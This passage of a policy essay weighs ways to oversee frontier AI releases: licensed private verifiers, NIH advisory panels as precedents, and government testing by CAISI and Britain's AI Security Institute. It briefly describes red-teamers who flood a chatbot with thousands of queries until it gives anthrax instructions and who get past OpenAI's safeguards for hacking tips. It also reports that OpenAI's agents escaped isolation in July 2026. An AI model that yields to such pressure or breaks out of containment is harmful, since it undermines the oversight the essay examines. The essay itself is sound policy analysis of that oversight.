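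For that reason, several critics of the June directive want the government to have a formal power to block models. Anthropic asked for one on the night it shut Fable down, to be exercised through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Ball wants Congress to pass a law that restrains the government as well as the industry. The government had already found a power to use, and a statute could attach conditions to it, though it can look odd to answer an abuse of power by granting more of it.

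A statute would do this only if it also dealt with export controls. The bills before Congress in December would create new ways to block a model, but an official who found the new procedure too slow could still use export controls unless Congress prevented it. Congress might be reluctant to do so, because export controls are fast and a real emergency might leave no time for a hearing. It could instead copy the drug rule and allow an immediate suspension that lapses unless the government explains its decision within a few days.

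### Competing private verifiers

Ball would give most of the technical work to private bodies, an idea he takes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who calls it a regulatory market. In her scheme, the public, through its elected representatives, should decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept and how to trade safety against usefulness and competition. Private regulators, which the government licenses and oversees, would work out how to reach those goals. Several would compete, so that methods could improve as quickly as the technology.

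Suppose Congress barred developers from running AI agents that can reach outside computers without permission. The law would not have to specify how to isolate the agents. One verifier might inspect a developer's network every month, while another might install software that watches the agents continuously. If the second method caught more breaches, developers and the licensing agency could move towards it without a new law.

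In *What Should Be Done*, Ball turns this into a plan for frontier AI. State laws already require developers to publish safety frameworks, and he would replace those laws with a federal requirement. Licensed verifiers would check whether each company follows its framework and how it governs the use of AI to build better AI. One verifier might specialise in cyberattacks and another in biological risks. Congress could make certification compulsory, or it could offer certified companies protection from some lawsuits or access to government contracts. Even if certification were voluntary, companies might find it hard to go without, because insurers and large customers would probably ask for it.

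He prefers private bodies to a government agency for three reasons. Private bodies can pay staff far more than the civil service can, and can buy computing power quickly. They are more likely to invent new kinds of audit, such as continuous checks by AI. Foreign governments may also trust a private verifier more than a US agency, which could spare companies repeated inspections abroad. National security agencies would still test models for the threats they know best.

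Ball discloses that he has a tie to Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, and that he was about to join OpenAI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all expressed support for the general idea. None of this refutes the plan, but lawmakers should ask why the companies that would pay for verification prefer it to an agency with a veto.

Critics say that verifiers would only check whether companies follow their own frameworks, an objection Khan also made to OpenAI's plan. Ball considers this criticism legitimate. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are currently best placed to write a decent one, and that verifiers working inside them would learn enough to write better ones in a few years. That is a reasonable description of the first year or two, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifiers would ever become stricter than their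 clients want.

Competition could make that less likely, because a strict verifier may lose clients to a lenient one. This is the main objection to the design. Credit rating agencies faced the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could shop around for the best rating, and the agencies gave their top rating to many securities that later collapsed.

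The government could remove much of this incentive by choosing the verifier itself. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar change in a two-year experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported that pollution was just within the legal limit when it was not. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. In AI, the same change would remove some of the competition Hadfield wants, because developers could no longer choose the verifier with the best methods.

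It also worked because someone could go back to the chimney and measure the smoke again. Hadfield's scheme depends on the government being able to identify bad private regulators and take away their licences. For frequent problems, such as agents that leave their test environment, the government could compare how often each regulator's clients have incidents. It could not do this for rare catastrophes, because there would be no incidents to count. A regulator whose clients have never had a disaster may be careful or merely lucky, and the licensing agency would have to examine its work in detail to find out which. That would take the kind of technical staff that Ball doubts the government can hire.

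## What would an NIH-style consensus body do?

The NIH avoids part of this hiring problem because most of the scientists on its panels keep their jobs at universities and hospitals and work for the agency a few days at a time. The NIH cannot keep a product off the market, but it can attach conditions to its research grants and ask panels to judge the evidence. It has used these methods on some questions that resemble the release of an AI model, including whether researchers could spread the first genetically engineered bacteria on a field.

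### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common laboratory bacterium might pick up genes from a cancer-causing virus and then escape. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments and asked the NIH to appoint expert advisers. The NIH did so that October, and the group became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

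The following February about 150 people, including 52 foreign scientists and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported the meeting's conclusion that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment.

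| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes inside, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

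The scientists agreed to put off a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They admitted that their risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in, with yearly meetings to reassess them. AI developers' safety frameworks follow a similar principle, and Anthropic originally modelled its safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels.

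The RAC then had to turn these principles into detailed rules. Its July 1975 draft drew many letters, most complaining that it was too lax. A new subcommittee rewrote it, and in December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. The NIH published the guidelines in June 1976, 16 months after Asilomar.

### How grants gave the committee its power

The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) explains that the government made the guidelines a condition of NIH funding, though some officials had wanted to issue them as regulations. In 1978 the NIH extended them to every recombinant DNA experiment at any institution that received NIH money for such research. A university with a single such grant therefore had to follow the guidelines in all its laboratories, even for work that a company paid for. It also had to run a local biosafety committee.

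Companies that took no NIH money were exempt. Members of Congress proposed bills to cover them, but none passed. A court confirmed in 1985 that the NIH could review companies' proposals but did not have to, the Pink Sheet reported. Many exempt companies submitted their plans anyway, partly because they needed NIH-funded hospitals to run their trials. By 2013, the RAC initially reviewed nearly all experiments that put new genes into patients.

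A researcher could still evade the rules by working abroad. In 1980 an American investigator avoided the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) by carrying out the first gene transfer experiments on people in Italy and Israel. The NIH barred the investigator from its funding, which is a severe punishment for an academic but would matter little to someone with private backers.

The first RAC members were scientists. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, later ordered the NIH to add people from outside science. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and others protested because they feared that laypeople would not understand the issues. In its later form, the committee had up to 21 members serving four-year terms. Most were scientists, and at least four had to know about fields such as ethics, law or public health. The committee met in public four times a year.

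### The decision to release bacteria outdoors

The 1976 guidelines banned the deliberate release of engineered organisms, so the NIH's environmental study from that year did not discuss it. The study did warn that organisms might escape from the laboratory experiments the guidelines allowed. If a dangerous one became established outside, ending the experiments would not stop it from spreading, just as a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights after publishing them.

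In 1978 the NIH gave its director the power to make exceptions. The director suggested that the RAC might write clearer standards for these decisions, but it never did. In September 1982 two scientists at Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked to spray altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. The natural bacteria help frost form on leaves. The scientists hoped the altered ones, which did not, would crowd them out and protect the crops.

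The NIH invited public comments and got none. RAC members raised concerns about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall, but voted 7–5 in favour of the plan, with two abstentions. The director put off the decision. The scientists cut the number of sites from six to one and resubmitted the plan, which the committee approved 19–0 in April 1983. The director gave final approval in June.

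Environmental groups sued, and a judge stopped the experiment a week before it was due to begin. The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) upheld that part of the order. The appeal judges found that the NIH had hardly considered what would happen if the bacteria spread beyond the field. The committee's whole record on the point was one sentence, taken almost word for word from the applicants' proposal. In it, the committee said that few live cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but did not address what the survivors might do.

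The panel of experts had been unanimous and still missed the most obvious question about the first outdoor release. A congressional subcommittee blamed the RAC's limited expertise and jurisdiction. Predicting where an altered bacterium will go is a job for ecologists rather than the molecular biologists who know how to alter it. Berg and colleagues had warned in 1975 that the people who made recombinant organisms generally did not study how those organisms survived in nature.

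The experiment took place in 1987, after more review, and did no known harm, so the RAC's conclusion was probably right. But the committee had not done the work to support it. A panel of machine-learning researchers could make a similar mistake about an AI model. They might judge its coding skill accurately but have little idea how long hospitals take to patch their computers.

### How the NIH relaxed its rules and closed the committee

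The RAC prepared better for gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients. In 1985 its working group published more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer. The committee approved its first human study in 1988, after a delay because the investigators were reluctant to hand over safety data before publishing it.

By the early 1990s the RAC was receiving many similar proposals, and the FDA was reviewing them too. The NIH and the FDA agreed in 1995 that the FDA would take the lead. The next year the NIH proposed abolishing the RAC. After public resistance, the NIH kept the committee as an adviser but took away its role in approving individual studies.

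After Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, investigators found that the FDA had not shared enough information with the NIH. They also found that many researchers were reporting serious side effects to the FDA but not to the NIH, although both agencies required it. The agencies later built a shared public database. The RAC also began giving its advice before local ethics and safety boards made their decisions, so that the boards could use it.

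Even so, the share of proposals the RAC reviewed publicly fell from 100% in 1992 to 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012. An Institute of Medicine panel concluded in 2013 that most of these reviews no longer added anything to the other checks, according to Medical Xpress (2013). The panel thought the NIH should consider using the RAC as a model for reviewing human research with other new technologies whose risks are unknown or significant. It also wanted the NIH director to choose which proposals needed review, because a committee that picks its own cases can keep itself going indefinitely.

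The NIH narrowed the criteria in 2016, after which only 1% of proposals qualified. In 2019 it ended the individual reviews, renamed the committee NExTRAC, and broadened its role to advising on new biotechnologies. According to a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the committee's members presented a plan for rebuilding trust in clinical research to the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, and learned that the meeting would be their last. This was probably the meeting announced in the Federal Register (2025) for 29 September 2025. However, an NIH web page still describes the committee as active.

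The RAC is a fairly encouraging precedent. It let research continue under strict rules, relaxed them as scientists learned more, and gave up work that another agency could do. But relaxing the rules was easy to justify because recombinant DNA turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, and the methods did not become much more dangerous each year. AI models keep gaining abilities, so a committee may have to tighten its rules just as developers are getting used to them. The NIH could also hand the review of gene therapy to an agency with the legal power to block it, and no such agency exists for AI.

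### The Consensus Development Program

From 1977 to 2013 the NIH also ran a programme that gave panels questions to answer by a deadline but no power over anyone's money. Its founders wanted doctors to adopt good treatments sooner and drop useless ones. Each topic had to be important and disputed, with enough research to answer the questions. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* describes how the programme's conferences worked in later years.

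Each panel had 12 to 16 unpaid members, including doctors, statisticians and people from outside medicine such as economists, lawyers and ethicists. They could not work for the health department or have a financial or career interest in the topic. They also could not have published on it or taken a public position. The specialists who had done the research could argue their case as speakers but could not vote.

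About six weeks before the conference, the panel received a systematic review of the evidence from an outside centre. It then followed a tight schedule:

1. For a day and a half, about 21 speakers presented evidence and took questions from the panel and the public. Three of them explained the systematic review, and the others were experts, chosen where possible to cover all sides.
2. On the afternoon and evening of the second day, the panel wrote a draft statement.
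3. On the third morning it read the draft to the audience, heard comments, revised the text in private and met reporters.
4. About six weeks later it published the final version, with only factual corrections and clearer wording.

The statement belonged to the panel and was not NIH policy. By the time the programme closed, its panels had produced more than 160.

Four consensus conferences mostly failed to change what doctors did, although they reached a reasonable share of their intended audience. The conferences covered breast cancer surgery, hormone tests for breast cancer, caesarean births and heart bypass operations. Researchers checked the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State against 12 recommendations from the conferences, comparing the two years before each conference with the second year after it.

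The programme was not entirely to blame for this. A National Academies volume also discusses ten studies of how medical practice changed around the time of randomised trials. Practice changed markedly in only four of them, and in two of those four the change had begun before the trial. Doctors who are slow to respond to a trial will probably also be slow to respond when a panel summarises it.

Many doctors had never heard of the panels. In late 1992 the HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed 267 heads of family medicine, neurology and cancer departments at medical schools. According to its report, *The NIH Consensus Development Program*, 52% said their department had recently run a course for doctors that covered a panel's findings. The figure was 77% for cancer and 30% for family medicine, where 27% of heads did not know the programme existed. Some of those who knew of it doubted that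 the panels had suitable members or gave practical enough advice. The survey measured teaching rather than treatment, so the hospital records are better evidence of what the programme achieved.

NIH's *Consensus Development Program* explains that the agency closed the programme because many other organisations now reviewed medical evidence. That is a reasonable explanation, and professional bodies did use the programme's statements to write guidelines. But its record gives little reason to hope that a respected panel can change behaviour by publishing its opinion. Unlike a family doctor, a frontier developer could not claim to have missed the panel's verdict, because everyone in the industry would hear it. But the developer would also have far more money at stake.

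### Risky research on pathogens

More recently, the NIH has used grant conditions to control experiments that make viruses or bacteria more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. Scientists do this work to learn which mutations could start a pandemic, but an altered virus could escape and start one.

From 2017, a panel of federal officials reviewed the riskiest research proposals before the government funded them. Third World Network (2020), an advocacy group critical of the biotechnology industry, complained that the government would not publish the panel members' names. It also pointed out that the panel had no authority over private experiments, and that officials had no reliable way to learn of them because the country had no register of such work.

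The White House wrote a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it. In June, NIH began terminating or suspending research that fell under the order, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) quotes NIH's definition, which covers work with an infectious agent or toxin if the work could cause disease by "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility".

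The order increased the penalties for breaking the rules. An institution can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. The order also required officials to plan how to control dangerous research that receives no federal money, and to propose new laws where they lacked the authority to control it. Grant conditions don't cover such research, which is also why private laboratories were outside the RAC's authority in the 1970s.

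The episode also shows how quickly rules of this kind can change. The policy had taken years to write, and a president replaced it the day before it was due to start, without a vote in Congress. That speed is useful in an emergency, but laboratories cannot plan around rules that the next order may replace.

### Would these methods work on AI developers?

The leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a threat to withhold research grants would not influence them. The threat could influence universities and some small open-weight developers, but they don't build the most capable models.

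On the model of the 1978 rule, the government could require any company that sells AI to a federal agency to submit all its frontier models to a panel, including those it sells only to private customers. This would give the government less leverage than the NIH has over universities, because an AI company can manage without federal customers, while a biology department could hardly survive without the NIH. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War suggests that a developer will risk military contracts over terms it dislikes. Insurers and large companies might have more influence if they refused to use models the panel had not reviewed.

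Speed is also a problem. The Berkeley scientists waited more than eight months from their first application to final approval, and an AI company may replace a model in that time. Even the 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 in 2026 worried the industry. But the RAC could handle routine cases quickly. In its later years, members read each proposal as it arrived and told the researcher within 15 days whether it needed a public hearing, half the time the June 2026 executive order allows the government with a frontier model. An AI panel could do the same if it had already agreed on what counts as routine.

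The two NIH panels also needed different kinds of evidence. The consensus programme took up only questions that researchers had already studied thoroughly. That requirement would rule out most of the important questions about frontier models, including loss of control, which has no large body of trials. Asilomar is the better model because the scientists there wrote usable rules while admitting how little they knew. They could do this partly because they had physical barriers that would work against almost any microbe. AI developers may not have such reliable barriers, since OpenAI's agents got out in July 2026 when the company thought it had isolated them.

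Choosing the members would be hard. The consensus programme's rules would exclude anyone who had published on a model's risks, taken a public position on them or held shares in the company, which would leave few AI safety experts. A panel could still include statisticians, security engineers, doctors and people who run power grids, with developers and their critics as witnesses. Such members would be harder to capture, but they would be more easily confused and would need good staff to explain the tests. The alternative is to follow the early RAC and appoint working researchers, who understand the technology but have a stake in its progress.

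The RAC's openness helped people trust it. The Institute of Medicine found that the RAC was the only body in the gene therapy system that reviewed proposals in public, since the FDA and the local boards met in private. An AI panel would have to discuss some attack methods in private, but it could still publish its members' names, its questions and its conclusions.

### The expert bodies that AI already has

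The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known attempt to gather the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads it, and 96 experts worked on the first full edition of January 2025, including advisers nominated by 30 countries. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, and a second edition came out in February 2026. The updates were a sensible way to keep up with a fast-moving field, and the report also uses good sources that have not been peer reviewed. It describes what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work, but it does not advise on whether a company should release a given model.

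The United Nations has a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. Their main task is to summarize the evidence each year, and the first summary is due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Their mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so they have no role in release decisions either. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, is also unlikely to give them early access to models, given its opposition.

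*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and reaching agreement on what it means. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report*, to which Bommasani contributed, summarises it well, but Bommasani knew of no established process for reaching agreement. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, take this on.

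The model for the consensus body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who try to reach agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

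Bommasani suggests starting small, with a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers, and debates and surveys at the conference. Two early topics would be which evaluations are trustworthy and which measures should be used to decide which models a law covers. Agreement on either would help a regulator more than another general statement about risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but nobody has settled what that means.

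AI researchers disagree about a great deal, which would make consensus difficult. Bommasani replies that climate scientists once disagreed too, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. This is persuasive for tests and thresholds, but less so for catastrophes. Bommasani acknowledges a criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement leads it to emphasise likely outcomes and play down extreme ones, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A release panel would exist largely to judge those risks, so it should publish minority opinions instead of averaging them into a single view.

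Industry influence is another concern, because AI companies help pay for NeurIPS and their employees attend in large numbers and hold some of its leadership posts. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But those rules mostly stop people from judging their colleagues' work, and they would not be enough if half the available experts worked for the company under review or its rivals.

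The IPCC is also slow. It has published six main assessments in 37 years, and the international AI report takes many months and more than a hundred people. Neither process could be repeated for each new model.

The EU's Scientific Panel comes closest to advising on particular models. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, its members can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect a specific model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate. But the panel does not review every model before release, and developers do not have to wait for its opinion.

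### What a release panel might look like

Neither Bommasani's paper nor any of the three bills before Congress in December 2026 sets out an NIH-style body that would judge individual releases, so its design has to be worked out from the precedents.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds software flaws much better than anything on the market. The developer sends a standing panel its test results, planned safeguards and the form of release it wants. Within 15 days, the panel decides whether the model raises a new question. If the model is only a little better than those already in use, the panel sends written comments and the developer goes ahead with the release.

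If it does raise a new question, the panel holds a hearing about two weeks later. The developer presents its case, outside testers describe what they found, and people who defend hospital networks explain how long repairs would take. The panel might find good support for a limited preview but not for publishing the weights, and say how confident it is and what further test would change its mind. Its findings would not be binding, so the developer could still publish the weights.

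The effect of the body's advice would depend on who else acted on it. Public advice gave doctors and insurers a reason to doubt aducanumab even after the FDA had approved it, and a hospital's insurer could treat a panel's warning about an AI model the same way. But a company that uses a model only internally has no customers to lose over a warning, and would have no reason to bring the model to the panel.

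A panel might do its most valuable work before a model is released. If it had already settled which tests to trust and which results would call for a hearing, officials could base later decisions on a published standard, which they lacked when they acted against Fable. The panel would need experts who could update the tests every few months, and developers willing to let them try the tests on unreleased models.

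## Could government laboratories test models without a power to approve them?

The American and British governments already test frontier models, although neither country has a law requiring government approval before release. Their testers can do the hands-on work that a panel of part-time advisers would depend on. Staff at the US national laboratories also have knowledge about weapons that no panel could discuss in public.

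### How a national laboratory works

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. It usually owns the buildings and equipment and hires a contractor to run each laboratory. A partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle runs Los Alamos, and a subsidiary of the engineering company Honeywell runs Sandia. The department decides what work it wants, reviews each contractor every year and pays a fee that depends partly on the review. Most of the laboratories' money comes from Congress through the department, though other agencies and private companies can pay for particular projects.

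The scientists work for the contractor, so civil service pay scales don't apply to them. This helps a laboratory compete for staff, though not with an AI company that offers millions.

Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons. Many of their staff have security clearances, and they have powerful computers on classified networks. Their knowledge of weapons is harder to reproduce than either of these. Aidinoff and Kaiser explain in *We've Been Here Before* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified from the start until officials release it. To test whether its model can help design a bomb, an AI company needs to know the right answers, which it cannot lawfully hold without government authorisation. Without them, its staff may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from one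 that is confident but wrong.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, found a way around this with Anthropic. From 2024 its experts questioned the company's Claude models in a classified setting. They later gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology is dangerous, which left out the secret information behind it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that screens conversations, and reported in August 2025 that it was 96% accurate in early tests. The public still does not know how much information about nuclear weapons the models could provide.

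Secrecy makes sense for that subject, but the government's advantage is smaller in other subjects. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about hacking, but so do private security firms, and no agency has a secret method for keeping advanced AI under control.

### CAISI's access and its budget

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

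NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what it could do for someone who got past them. CAISI can run tests on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS. Some of the models it has tested remain unreleased. The announcement mentions no pass mark and no minimum time for testing. For the most capable models, the June executive order lets developers offer up to 30 days for testing.

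CAISI has little money for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Third Way put CAISI's budget at $15 million. If each tester cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 25 of them and leave nothing for computing.

The centre also lacks a permanent head. The director who took over after the dismissal in April resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in. ABC News reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials also told ABC News that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

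Some work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. But a benchmark is only a test, and hospitals and insurers would also want to know how particular models scored on it.

### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4

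A test that CAISI published in May, before it stopped publishing, shows that such a body can independently check a company's claims. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released an open-weight model called V4 Pro. By the company's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models that were two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

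CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers. It chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same score, which suggests that it had set the model up properly. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
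| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing software (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Moving software to another programming language (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges | 32%, estimated from a sample | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the public science questions but scores well below it on tests whose questions developers could not easily have seen. A buyer who read only the company's report would not have learned of this gap.

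To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

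The measured gap between open and closed models depends on which skills the testers choose. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only cyberattack skills and found that V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The British figure is more useful to someone who defends a hospital network.

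CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's consent to run its tests, because anyone can download the weights. That makes open-weight models the easiest for a government to test independently, though only after they are released. The published results also cover only the model's abilities and don't show how easily someone could get it to help with an attack.

### The British institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Pay below the most senior level goes up to £145,000. That is high for the British government, but some staff turned down packages worth millions to work there.

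The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a team trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When the chatbot refused, the team used a program to send it thousands of questions until it complied. The team also took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

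The institute also measures what models can do without restrictions. One test requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI finished it much faster. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published findings six days later.

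But the institute warned in July that cheap tests may understate how good a model is at cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An attacker with more computing power than the tester can let the model try for longer. Khan thinks computing is a fairly small cost for CAISI, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one, and sees expert staff as the main constraint. Khan is probably right about sets of short questions, but the institute's warning is a safer guide to budgeting for long tests with many AI agents.

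The institute publishes a lot of its work, including a report on trends, announced by the UK government, that draws on two years of tests. Its free testing software, Inspect, is widely used, and CAISI used it on DeepSeek V4. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It says developers give it privileged access to their development approaches, while The Star says its researchers don't learn how the top models are trained. Both may be true if companies share some methods and withhold the most valuable ones.

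It has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, but companies have kept selling their models. Developers made some of those models safer by repairing particular weaknesses the tests revealed, but they still decided when a repair was good enough.

The institute's access is voluntary. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Access returned after 17 days. A British law could require companies to share models as a condition of selling them in Britain, but a developer under pressure from Washington might delay selling there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer that the institute depend less on early access. They suggest that it help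 set standards for private testing firms and do more research on questions such as how to trace the actions of AI agents.

### OpenAI's plan for a stronger CAISI

OpenAI's June 2026 plan would start by building up CAISI. Congress would make the centre permanent, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior official. The centre could hire quickly under rules like those for the government's semiconductor programme, and would get classified computing. Its tests would become compulsory for the most capable models only once it had enough staff and expertise.

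CAISI would recommend fixes instead of ruling on the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. OpenAI also wants private assessors, certified by CAISI, to periodically check the models companies use internally and how much AI is speeding up AI development.

Khan sees the deadline as the weakest point. Suppose CAISI can finish two evaluations a month and five models arrive in the same month, each with a 30-day limit. Three could go on sale untested without anyone breaking a rule. Models would therefore go untested in the months when developers released the most. Khan suggests more funding or a limited extension when CAISI runs late. An extension seems a fair compromise, since it gives the testers more time without letting them hold a model indefinitely.

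The plan would also have CAISI develop its tests together with the companies. Some collaboration is unavoidable, because the companies have most of the expertise, but whoever writes the test for a dangerous ability largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan wants CAISI to keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and have outsiders check them.

Timing is another difficulty. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that while CAISI was still hiring, California's reporting rules would disappear before CAISI was ready to replace them.

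Congress has made a little progress towards the first step. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. Khan estimates that a related House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times what CAISI gets now.

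### Should the government build the models too?

A more radical proposal would move frontier AI development into a government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at essentially all intellectual work. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs and created Los Alamos.

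In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks what would make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it is wise. One possible legal route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies and make companies accept contracts for national defence. The government could use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far.

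Inside the project, technical staff would report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency halt. Before each new stage, the developers would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to forbid a new training run or refuse to give a model wider permissions.

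So the board would again have the power to say no, this time within the government. It would need to be very independent, because the government would badly want the project to succeed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear complex after the war, had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the two jobs between new agencies in 1974, partly for that reason.

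The best argument for a government project is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models' weights. That is a good reason for the government to help guard the weights, which it can do without taking over the companies.

The nuclear precedent also gives little reason to expect secrecy to work for long. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that the Soviet Union built its own bombs sooner than many American officials expected, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project. When American physicists began to hold back papers on nuclear fission, Soviet scientists noticed the gap and took it as confirmation that the subject was important. In the United States, officials used classification against critics of nuclear policy, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence.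 A government AI project could give officials the same means of silencing people who thought its models unsafe, and outside testers would have no company to ask for access.

### When does voluntary testing become approval?

In Britain, government testing has not become a form of approval. Developers release models even after the institute has broken their safeguards, and the institute can still criticise them. On 30 November, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

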